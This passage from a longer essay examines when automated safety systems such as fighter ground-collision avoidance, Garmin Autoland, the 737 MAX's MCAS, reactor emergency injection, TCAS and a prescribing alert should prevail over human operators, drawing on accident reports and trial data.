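For the parent, the best remedy is a second test. If a retest were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, wrongful blocks would fall from 227 million a year to 227,000, and the system would still stop nearly every drunk driver. In practice some errors would repeat, since a faulty sensor or a drunk passenger would still be there a minute later. Even if a tenth of the wrongful blocks were repeated, they would fall to about 23 million a year, or 15 percent of all blocks. The retest could use a directed breath, which is easier to measure.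 NHTSA would have to decide whether that is compatible with passive detection, but only drivers the car had already blocked would need to give one.

A drunk driver fleeing a fire would fail every test, so the car would also need an override that does not depend on sobriety, works immediately and needs no phone signal. A confirmation button would be too weak, because alcohol impairs the judgement the driver needs to decide whether to press it. The car could allow one short trip before requiring a reset, or limit its speed. But a limit of 30 km/h that gets someone away from an attacker could be dangerous on a motorway and too slow for reaching a hospital an hour away.

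A record of each use would discourage abuse, but automatic reports to the police might also discourage people in real danger. One compromise would be to store the record in the car and let investigators read it only after a crash or with a court order.

Some drunk drivers would use the override anyway. If one in ten did, the system would lose a tenth of its benefit, or about $16 billion a year on the earlier estimate. With 227 million wrongful blocks, the override would still be worthwhile if it reduced the average harm of each by more than about $73. If a second test had already cut the wrongful blocks to 23 million, the override would have to save about $730 on each. The override could therefore be stricter in a system that rarely mistook sober drivers for drunk ones.

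## Aircraft that take over from the pilot

When an F-16 or F-35 fighter is seconds from the ground, its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) calculates whether the current flight path ends in a crash, pulls the aircraft up if necessary and gives control back to the pilot. This is easier than deciding whether a car should intervene when its driver seems drunk, which requires a guess about the whole trip ahead. Garmin's Autoland, on smaller private and business aircraft, takes over for much longer, flying to an airport and landing there. Both systems follow rules written by engineers and do not learn from data.

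### How the ground collision system works

Auto GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in another task or unconscious after a hard turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

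Warnings had not solved the problem. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, recount that a military review in 2005 and 2006 found the rate of these crashes unchanged despite numerous ground-warning systems. Needless warnings led pilots to switch such systems off, and a disoriented or unconscious pilot could not respond to a correct one. Auto GCAS therefore acts by itself:

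1. It locates the aircraft on a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. It projects the flight path forward and compares it with the ground ahead.
3. If the path leads into the ground, it waits until about 1.5 seconds before a pull-up would come too late.
4. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, so that the pilot feels five times the normal force of gravity.
5. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

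The 1.5 seconds came from flight tests. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The engineers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic pull-up if it was forceful and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, but would find an earlier one a nuisance. The same 1.5 seconds has to allow for errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted manoeuvre. At 900 km/h, a jet covers 375 metres in that time.

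Earlier designers defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but the height a jet needs to recover depends on its speed and angle. When two pilots passed out over Nevada in separate incidents in 2020, the system pulled one jet up at about 2,600 feet above the ground and the other at about 4,000, according to Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives the system's three design priorities, in order:

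1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft go out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, attacks ground targets, fights other aircraft or flies in close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

Auto GCAS puts preventing crashes last among its priorities. This makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, and they would probably leave it off much of the time if it kept interrupting low-level attacks. The test pilots these researchers interviewed trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

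### What the pilot can still do

Pilots insisted on final authority, so the test team at first let them override the system at any time. The NASA engineer Mark Skoog, quoted in an entry on the technology by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, said that an override of just 0.3 seconds could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet of height, so the engineers locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during the recovery. The pilot can still pull up harder, within the aircraft's limits. To cancel the recovery, the pilot presses a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushes the stick with 19 pounds of force.

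This design makes it hard to override the system by accident, as a pilot who has just woken up in a dive might do by moving the stick the wrong way. A pilot who can see that the map is wrong only has to hit the switch to override it deliberately.

Test pilots accepted more automation than their insistence on authority would suggest. Koltai, Ho and colleagues asked 15 of them how much automation they would be comfortable with on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale (*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*). Most chose level 7, at which the computer acts and then always reports to the human. However, these pilots had worked with the system for years, and a number of them thought their colleagues would benefit from it but that they would not need it themselves.

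### Why waiting makes the prediction easier

An alert and competent pilot normally pulls up before the system triggers, so a pilot who is still heading for the ground at that point is much more likely than average to need help. The system does not have to detect whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or mistaken about their height, because the same pull-up works in every case.

Suppose fighters dive towards the ground 10,000 times, and in 10 of these dives the pilot will not recover. A machine that always took over ten seconds early would be right 10 times and wrong 9,990 times, a precision of 0.1 percent. If the machine waited until a trigger point by which 999 in 1,000 of the capable pilots had pulled up, it would take over from the 10 pilots who need help and from about 10 who do not. Its precision would rise to 50 percent without any sensor on the pilot. A false takeover would also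 do less harm, because the pilot was about to pull up too.

This reasoning assumes that pilots fly the same way with the system as without it. Three of the 15 test pilots said that having it would change the way they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower. If pilots come to treat the machine's trigger point as their own, more of the capable pilots will reach it, and their safety will depend more on the machine.

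The head-up display shows two chevrons that move together and meet when the automatic pull-up begins. The test pilots disagreed about this cue because it gives pilots a chance to pull up before the machine does, but also shows them how close to the ground they can fly without triggering it.

Waiting until the last safe moment also uses up the safety margin, so a large enough error in the map or the aircraft's position would leave no time for a second attempt. Automation in other aircraft has contributed to crashes by acting on false data. The method also works only if a computer can calculate the last safe moment. A computer can calculate this for mountains because they don't move, but not for a drunk driver who is about to set off through traffic.

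### Saves, false alarms and crashes

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft, all F-16s, and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so they may differ because one is older. The Air Force began using the system on the F-35 in 2019, and Asia Times reported in 2020 that it had not yet saved an F-35A, the Air Force's version.

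Airman Magazine describes one of the first four saves. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, which had drained the blood from his brain. The jet fell from more than three miles up to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, called over the radio for him to recover. With less than four seconds left before impact, the aircraft rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off. O'Sullivan could not tell at first whether the student or the machine had pulled up. After the flight, the recording from the head-up display showed that it was the machine.

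Counting an incident as a save requires judging whether the pilot would have recovered without the system. Both pilots in the Nevada incidents woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, but the Air Force Safety Center concluded that they would have been too late on their own.

The Safety Center reported eight cases of pilots losing consciousness from g-forces in the 2020 fiscal year, including those two. Nobody was hurt. Some of the other six happened in aircraft types that lack the system, and a second pilot may have helped in the trainers. Still, a machine that took over whenever a pilot passed out would sometimes act when the aircraft was in no immediate danger.

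Less is known about needless pull-ups. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, and test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that it did not act sooner than they would have. This is good evidence for the timing, but it comes from planned tests and from people who helped develop the system. Neither the Air Force Research Laboratory nor Lockheed Martin reports the number of needless pull-ups in service alongside its count of saves.

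Pilots have also continued to die in this kind of crash. Major Stephen Del Bagno of the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, died when his F-16 crashed on a training flight in April 2018. Air Force Times' *Thunderbirds pilot killed in crash lost consciousness in high-G maneuver* (2018) reports that he was unconscious for about five seconds and began to recover about a second before impact. The crash was a failure of Auto GCAS only if the system was installed and switched on, and the cause of the accident doesn't show whether it was. Koltai and colleagues came across gossip that the system didn't work, but the crashed aircraft it referred to had never had the system.

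The U.S. Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version of the system in May 2026, according to its article *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*.

### Autoland and a crew that was awake

An unconscious pilot in level flight is a different problem. In 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure, and its pilots did not answer the radio for nearly four hours before it crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. A ground collision system would have had nothing to react to for most of that time. The Air Current reports that this accident inspired Autoland, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 2020. FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* lists three ways in which it can start:

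- A pilot in distress or a passenger activates it, which takes a single press of a button.
- The system detects erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds. If not, it takes over.
- Cabin pressure falls, and a separate emergency mode brings the aircraft down to a lower altitude. The system then checks whether the pilot responds, and takes over if not.

Autoland chooses an airport based on factors such as runway size, wind and rain. It announces its plans over the radio in a synthetic voice, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. Pilots can cancel it at their discretion, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. Garmin worried more about frightened passengers interfering, so it gave them a touchscreen for talking to air traffic controllers, to keep their hands away from the flight controls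 and the autopilot disconnect button.

By October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had Garmin Autoland, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded use in a real emergency. It happened on 20 December 2025, after a King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to the operator's account in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots immediately put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent began automatically, and Autoland then activated.

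The system chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. But both pilots were conscious and had decided to leave the system on. Another pilot heard one of them on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, reporting the loss of pressure, but the airport's tower treated the aircraft as having no working radio. The airport closed to other traffic, and the King Air landed safely 36 minutes after takeoff, according to the times in AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*.

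If the system followed the sequence the FAA describes, it checked for a response from the pilots, detected none and classed them as incapacitated. Cars that make an emergency stop when the driver is unresponsive use a similar test. The Colorado flight exposed a weakness of this test, which cannot distinguish an operator who is unable to respond from one who is content to let the machine continue.

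### Whether the pilots should have taken back control

The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, defended the decision. The pilots were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft, and they did not know why the pressure had failed. They monitored the system, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. US rules also allow the pilot in command to depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires. But the King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies "resulting from pilot incapacitation". The FAA told The Air Current that partially incapacitated pilots may use it too, but these pilots were not even partially incapacitated. The pilots received both praise and condemnation.

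The limit in the manual reflects how Garmin got the system certified. Automatic landing systems on airliners need two or three copies of critical equipment, and the safety target for airliners is at most one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Garmin argued that a system used only after the pilot could no longer fly could meet a lower standard, and US and European regulators generally agreed. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would tell The Air Current which requirements had been relaxed.

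A hypothetical example shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose pilots become incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and Autoland fails in one emergency out of 1,000. Its failures would then cause one crash in a billion flight hours, and it would save nearly every flight whose pilot was incapacitated. If conscious crews also used it in other emergencies that were nine times as common, its failures would cause ten times as many crashes unless the crews caught them in time.

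A capable crew also has a better alternative to Autoland than an unconscious crew does, because it can land the plane itself. A failure rate of one in 1,000 is excellent when the alternative is almost certain death, but poor when the pilots would land safely in 9,999 out of 10,000 such emergencies. Pilots who supervise the system can reduce the extra risk only if they know what can go wrong. The manual does not mention, for example, that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again. The Air Current expects that if the flight had ended badly, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame, whether or not they had the information they needed to supervise the system.

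On the published facts, the pilots' decision to leave Autoland on during the descent over the mountains was defensible. A shortage of oxygen can impair judgement before it causes unconsciousness, so a crew that has just lost cabin pressure has some reason to doubt its own condition. The operator's reasons apply less well to the landing, when the aircraft had left the high mountains, was low enough for the pilots to breathe normally and faced only a light wind. The pilots had not publicly explained their thinking when The Air Current published its account, and they may have had other reasons.

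Official findings might settle some of this, but neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aircraft accidents, appears to have published any. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* quotes the FAA as saying that it was investigating. The NTSB said it was collecting information to decide whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. According to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026), Garmin's position in June 2026 was that the system had performed as expected and that the company was learning from the event.

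### Seconds or minutes of machine control

Auto GCAS can wait until a crash is imminent because a pull-up takes only seconds. Autoland needs many minutes and enough fuel to reach an airport, so it may have to start while the flight path still looks safe. It then has to infer the pilot's condition from indirect signs, such as erratic flying or a lack of response. In general, systems that need more time to correct a problem must act earlier and guess more about the operator.

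A wrong guess also causes more disruption when the machine stays in control for longer. A needless pull-up interrupts the pilot briefly, but a needless Autoland can close an airport and mislead controllers for a quarter of an hour. Autoland does have time to check for a response before it takes over, and the pilot has time to cancel it. But cancelling is the only way to intervene, so a crew that wants Autoland to keep flying cannot correct what it tells controllers. During the Colorado flight, one of the pilots said over the radio that they could communicate only on the emergency frequency, and someone else replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. A button that let pilots confirm they were conscious and regain the radio while Autoland kept flying would solve this problem without weakening the protection for a crew that had passed out.

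## Accidents in which the wrong party prevailed

An automatic pull-up saves a pilot only if the system's data are correct. In 2018 and 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners acted on data from a faulty sensor and pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The two crashes killed 346 people. In the accidents at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and over the German town of Überlingen in 2002, the automatic system responded correctly and people acted against it. All these systems followed fixed rules.

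### Software that undid the pilots' corrections

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), they make the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle passed a threshold with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilot then had to pull harder, as the regulations required.

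The *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) describes flaws in the original design of MCAS. The system relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. A pilot could interrupt it with the trim switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset the software, and five seconds later it acted again if the sensor still showed a high angle. Each command moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees from its current position, so several commands could tilt it too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the column.

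If a pilot reversed 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree MCAS movement, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of place after five rounds, the same as after one uncorrected movement.

In principle, the pilots could always override MCAS, but the trim switch stopped it for only five seconds at a time. To keep it off, they had to use the cutout switches between the seats, which shut down the stabiliser's electric motor. They would know to do this only if they recognised that the stabiliser was moving when it shouldn't.

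### One crew that coped and two that did not

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation, describes a Lion Air MAX whose replacement angle sensor read 21 degrees too high. Throughout the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October 2018, the stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn of a stall. MCAS activated repeatedly until the crew used the cutout switches, and they landed safely. When the crew reported the malfunctions, they did not mention the stick shaker or the switches. An alert that the two angle sensors disagreed might have helped mechanics find the fault, but on the MAX this alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

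The next morning the same aircraft left Jakarta as Lion Air Flight 610, with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes, so the captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which the first officer took more than a minute to find. Ten seconds after he began reading it, the flaps were fully up and MCAS activated. In just over four minutes it pushed the nose down 17 times, and each time the pilots trimmed it back up. Meanwhile an air traffic controller kept giving them new headings, and the first officer continued with the airspeed checklist, which was the wrong one for stopping MCAS. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training had mentioned the software.

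Fortune (2018) reported that early flight data showed the pilots pulling on the column with as much as 100 pounds of force in the final seconds.

The FAA studied the flight from Denpasar and concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge could identify the failure and handle it using existing procedures. One success was weak evidence for this, given that the next crew had failed. On 7 November the agency ordered airlines to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Four months later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off, again after a false sensor reading, and all 157 people on board died.

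Boeing's safety assessment of the MAX made assumptions about how pilots would recognise and respond to unintended MCAS activation, and the NTSB was concerned that the two crews' responses did not fit them. It also noted that FAA guidance gave manufacturers no clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots. Aerospace America quotes the board's finding that the alerts in these accidents did not prompt the pilots to perform the right procedure immediately. The false angle reading that triggered MCAS also set off misleading alarms about speed and stalling, so the pilots had to diagnose the fault while their instruments were unreliable.

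### What the redesign did for the pilots' power to override

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software.

| Change | What the software now does | Effect on the pilots' power to override |
|---|---|---|
| Two sensors compared | Switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time | Pilots have nothing to override, because MCAS does not act on the disputed reading |
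| One activation per event | Lets MCAS act once, then waits until the angle has fallen well below the threshold | The trim switch no longer resets MCAS, so a correction lasts |
| Limited movement | Switches MCAS off before the stabiliser has moved too far for the column to counter | Pilots can keep the aircraft level by pulling, without identifying the fault |
| Cross-check between computers | Lets one flight computer shut out wrong stabiliser commands from the other | Safety does not depend on how quickly the pilots react |

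The two angle-of-attack sensors on the Lion Air aircraft differed by about 21 degrees, so comparing them would have been enough to stop MCAS. Boeing set the limit for disagreement at 5.5 degrees because two working sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage never agree exactly. A lower limit would have switched MCAS off needlessly, and a higher one would have let more false readings through.

A pilot can interrupt the single activation by using the trim switch. MCAS then pauses, and when the pilot releases the switch, it may complete the rest of its original command but cannot start a new one. Even if this safeguard failed, the limit on stabilizer movement would leave the pilots able to fly with the column, and Boeing says they can override MCAS this way.

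The FAA also required pilot training and eight new or revised procedures, and the sensor-disagreement alert now works on every MAX. But the agency's main requirement was that safe flight must not depend on the crew carrying out an emergency procedure in time after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. In its 2018 order, the agency had assumed that a better procedure would be enough.

Switching MCAS off when in doubt has little downside, because it matters only at high angles of attack that airliners rarely reach. With MCAS off, the control column feels lighter at those angles than the rules permit, but the crew can still fly to an airport and land. The redesign still accepts some risk from a single sensor, because MCAS keeps using one sensor when the aircraft detects an electrical fault in the other. The FAA considers a second failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and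 a false reading could then activate MCAS only once.

### Hard and soft limits

MCAS differs from the flight limits on Airbus's modern airliners, where computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. In normal operation these limits act as a hard veto, and the computers keep the aircraft below a maximum angle of attack however far back the pilot pulls the sidestick. Boeing has traditionally preferred limits that act as a soft veto, which resist the pilot or give a warning but let the pilot override them.

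Qantas Flight 72 showed that a hard limit can cause harm when it acts on false data. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight computers twice pitched the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. When the captain pulled back on the sidestick, the aircraft at first did not respond. More than 100 people were injured, many of them when they hit the ceiling because they were not wearing seat belts. The crew regained control and landed safely.

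The A330 already compared several sensors and filtered out brief spikes, but the filter failed when two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. A comparison like the one Boeing added to MCAS therefore protects against the sensor faults its designers anticipated, and pilots may still need a way to override the machine when a different fault occurs.

Hard limits can also disappear when a pilot most needs them. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of another A330, Air France Flight 447, over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the computers dropped the protection against stalling, and the pilots stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the sea. Harel's *Rule-based AI in Model-based Emergency Control* describes this as a machine forcing control onto operators who then failed. A soft limit might not have helped, since the pilots held the nose up despite repeated stall warnings.

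A system therefore can't be judged only by whether it allows an override. The original MCAS was easier to override than an Airbus limit, at least in principle, but the override wore off after five seconds, and a lasting one required the pilots to diagnose the problem.

### Three Mile Island and the water that seemed too high

At Three Mile Island, the operators could easily override the emergency cooling system, and they did. High pressure kept the reactor's cooling water from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser held water under a cushion of steam, which absorbed changes in pressure.

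At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the plant lost the water supply to its steam generators. The reactor shut down within 12 seconds. A relief valve on the pressuriser had opened correctly to let out excess pressure, but then it stuck open. A light in the control room indicated whether the valve had been signalled to close, not whether it had actually closed, so the operators believed that it was shut. The leak continued for more than two hours.

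Two minutes into the accident at Three Mile Island, falling pressure automatically started high-pressure injection, which pumped in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and the operators took this to mean that the whole system had plenty of water. They had been trained to keep the level within limits and not let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, which would leave no steam cushion. They stopped one pump four and a half minutes into the accident and a second at ten and a half minutes. According to the President's Commission on the accident, they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

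The level was misleading because the reactor was losing water through the top of the pressuriser. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system turned to steam, which took up space that water should have filled, so the pressuriser could look full while the reactor was running short of water. The control room displayed temperature and pressure, but no instrument showed directly that those readings together meant the water was boiling.

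More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Later they also switched off the main coolant pumps to protect them from vibration, and soon afterwards the reactor core began to overheat. The commission estimated that the metal casing had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods, and concluded that full injection would have prevented damage to the core even with the valve stuck open.

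The operators based their decision on what they had learned and what they could see, so more care or alertness might not have changed it. Their decision was also predictable. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back injection as the pressuriser level rose. That reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and no serious harm followed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed both reactors, wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. Neither the company nor the NRC passed clear instructions to other plants.

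### When operators may stop injection

Eight days after the accident began, NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) set conditions for Babcock & Wilcox reactors. If low pressure has started high-pressure injection automatically, operators must leave it running until one of these is true:

- Both low-pressure injection pumps are delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute each, and the situation has been stable for 20 minutes.
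- High-pressure injection has run for 20 minutes, and the water in every pipe to and from the reactor is at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point at the current pressure. If operators stop injection and cannot keep this margin, they must start it again.

The bulletin also told plants to instruct operators not to rely on the pressuriser level alone. The temperature margin is a better guide because it shows how close the water is to boiling, which the operators had failed to recognise.

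The new rule would have forbidden what the operators did. They stopped the first pump after it had run for only about two and a half minutes, and the second after about eight and a half. Between 20 minutes and an hour into the accident, the water was at about 550°F, its boiling point at that pressure. Under the new rule, they could have stopped injection at that pressure only if every temperature reading was about 500°F or lower.

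The first bulletin also told plants to ensure that operators did not override automatic safety systems, with no general exception. Nine days later, NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) allowed operators of Westinghouse reactors to override a system if leaving it on would make the plant unsafe. Its example was water injection that threatened the reactor vessel, the steel container around the core. Cold water under high pressure can strain the vessel.

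Parts of these rules were dropped before the end of the year. NRC's *Summary of Meeting Held on October 12, 1979* (1979) records that NRC staff, the three reactor manufacturers and the plant owners' representatives saw no need for a fixed 20-minute period. They wanted one set of criteria for all pressurised water reactors, easy for operators to monitor and reliable enough never to mislead them about the amount of water.

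The rule on the main coolant pumps changed even more. Within days of the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC required operators to keep some pumps running, because stopping them had helped to uncover the core. The manufacturers then calculated that with certain small leaks, running the pumps would push out more water, and stopping them later could make matters worse. New NRC bulletins required operators to stop every pump immediately once the reactor had shut down and low pressure had started injection. By October the participants agreed that this rule, though clear, was also too strict, since operators needed time to find out whether there was a leak.

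### Überlingen and two opposite instructions

The collision over Überlingen involved the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which advises pilots but does not fly the aircraft. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and, when two come dangerously close, issues instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control. The German investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) gives the following sequence of events.

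| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | The crew starts to descend just as TCAS calls "climb, climb" | TCAS calls "descend, descend", and the crew complies about two seconds later |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS calls for a faster descent |
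| 13 | | The crew tells the controller about the TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS calls for a faster climb | |

A copilot with no official duties on the Tupolev pointed out that TCAS was instructing the crew to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then reported traffic on their right, although the Boeing was on their left. Both aircraft were descending when they collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

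The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet, which would have taken it safely below the Boeing if the Boeing had also ignored TCAS and stayed level. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. They collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. A rule about which to follow would therefore have been useful even if TCAS and controllers gave equally good instructions, much as drivers benefit from agreeing on which side of the road to use.

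The crews had no such common rule. BFU found that international and national regulations, manufacturers' instructions and airlines' procedures for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that ambiguous international rules had led regulators and manufacturers to interpret the procedures differently. The Tupolev crew chose wrongly, but they had received the controller's instruction first and had already begun to follow it. BFU also blamed the controller's late response to the conflict and the Swiss air navigation company's tolerance of night shifts in which one controller worked while the other rested.

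Pilots trained in the United States already put TCAS first, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a pilot's analysis of the accident, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) now agrees. Under ICAO's procedures, pilots must immediately follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend, even if a controller has told them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence over TCAS because it detects only other aircraft. A crew that cannot follow a TCAS instruction must still not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports that it is responding to TCAS, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

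There are good reasons to prefer TCAS to the controller at that moment. TCAS coordinates its instructions to the two aircraft, whereas the Zurich controller instructed only one crew and did not learn what the other was doing until 13 seconds before the collision. TCAS also calls for a manoeuvre only when two aircraft are already too close, by which point normal control has usually failed. Auto GCAS likewise gains accuracy by waiting.

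### Authority that depends on stated conditions

The changes made after these accidents specify when the human should prevail and when the machine should, rather than always giving one of them final authority.

| System | The machine's action or instruction stands | It gives way |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS | While the two sensors agree and MCAS has not used up its one command | When the sensors disagree or the stabiliser reaches its limit, and whenever the pilot trims against it |
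| Emergency injection | Until the water is at least 50°F below boiling | When the margin is large enough, or when injection threatens the reactor vessel |
| TCAS | Whenever it tells a crew to climb or descend | When complying would endanger the aircraft, or a more urgent warning sounds |

After the accidents, MCAS lost authority while emergency injection and TCAS gained it, because the harm from acting wrongly and from failing to act differs between systems. MCAS can crash the aircraft if it acts when it shouldn't, whereas the control column feels too light if it fails to act when needed, so the software no longer acts when its sensors disagree. With emergency injection, too little water can destroy the core and extra water is usually manageable, so operators who are unsure should leave it running.

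The conditions for overriding a safety system also need to be specific. Telling operators not to override it "unless it is unsafe to continue" would probably not have saved the core at Three Mile Island, because the operators thought that filling the pressuriser was unsafe. Requiring the 50°F margin would have ruled out their override. ICAO's exception for danger to the aircraft has a similar weakness, since a crew could persuade itself that climbing was dangerous. The ban on manoeuvring in the opposite direction removes most of that weakness, and it would have forbidden the Tupolev's descent even if the crew had doubted TCAS.

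A specific condition helps only if a person or machine can check it in time. Software can compare two angle sensors continuously, but an operator can apply the 50°F rule only if the control room displays the margin clearly or the operator has time to calculate it. This may be a reason to let machines check the conditions even when a human makes the final decision.

Someone also has to foresee a conflict between operator and machine before a rule can settle it. Lion Air's mechanics could have learned about the faulty sensor the night before the crash, but the crew that had successfully overridden the machine left the override out of its report. The nuclear industry had 18 months to learn from Davis-Besse, where operators had wrongly overridden the machine without serious harm, but the warnings never reached the control room at Three Mile Island.

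## Checking orders before they take effect in medicine and trading

A prescription or a share order is a written instruction before it takes effect, so a machine can check it, hold it back and give the person time to reconsider. The machines in the last two sections intervened in aircraft and reactors that were already running. The three systems in this section differ in how hard they make it to push an order through. A drug alert at two medical centres in Philadelphia was close to a hard veto. Citigroup's order system in London combined hard vetoes with soft ones that a trader could override with a single click. AI Consult, a tool for clinicians in Nairobi, lets them carry on after they acknowledge its most serious warnings. The drug alert and Citigroup's trading limits followed fixed rules, while AI Consult uses a language model.

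### A nearly hard veto on two drugs

Warfarin slows blood clotting. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic combination, strengthens its effect, so a patient who takes both may bleed dangerously. Ordinary computer alerts had improved prescribing only modestly, largely because clinicians often dismissed them. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania therefore tested an alert they called a nearly "hard stop" and published the results in 2010.

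In a trial that began in August 2006, researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either this alert or standard practice. They counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 percent) with the near-hard veto and 20 of 148 (13.5 percent) in the control group. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes this as a fourfold improvement. Clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes after 43 percent of alerts with the veto, compared with 86 percent in the control group, so the veto stopped about half of the orders that would otherwise have gone through.

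The university's ethics board ended the trial early, after six months. Four patients in the veto group had waited for a drug they needed immediately, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm.

The veto delayed urgent treatment for four patients, but it also stopped few orders. At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders anyway, so the veto stopped roughly 85 more. If all four delays were among those 85, about one in 21 of the extra stops held up urgent treatment. By the threshold rule, the veto would still be worthwhile if, on average, stopping each of the other 81 orders prevented more than a twentieth of the harm that a delay caused.

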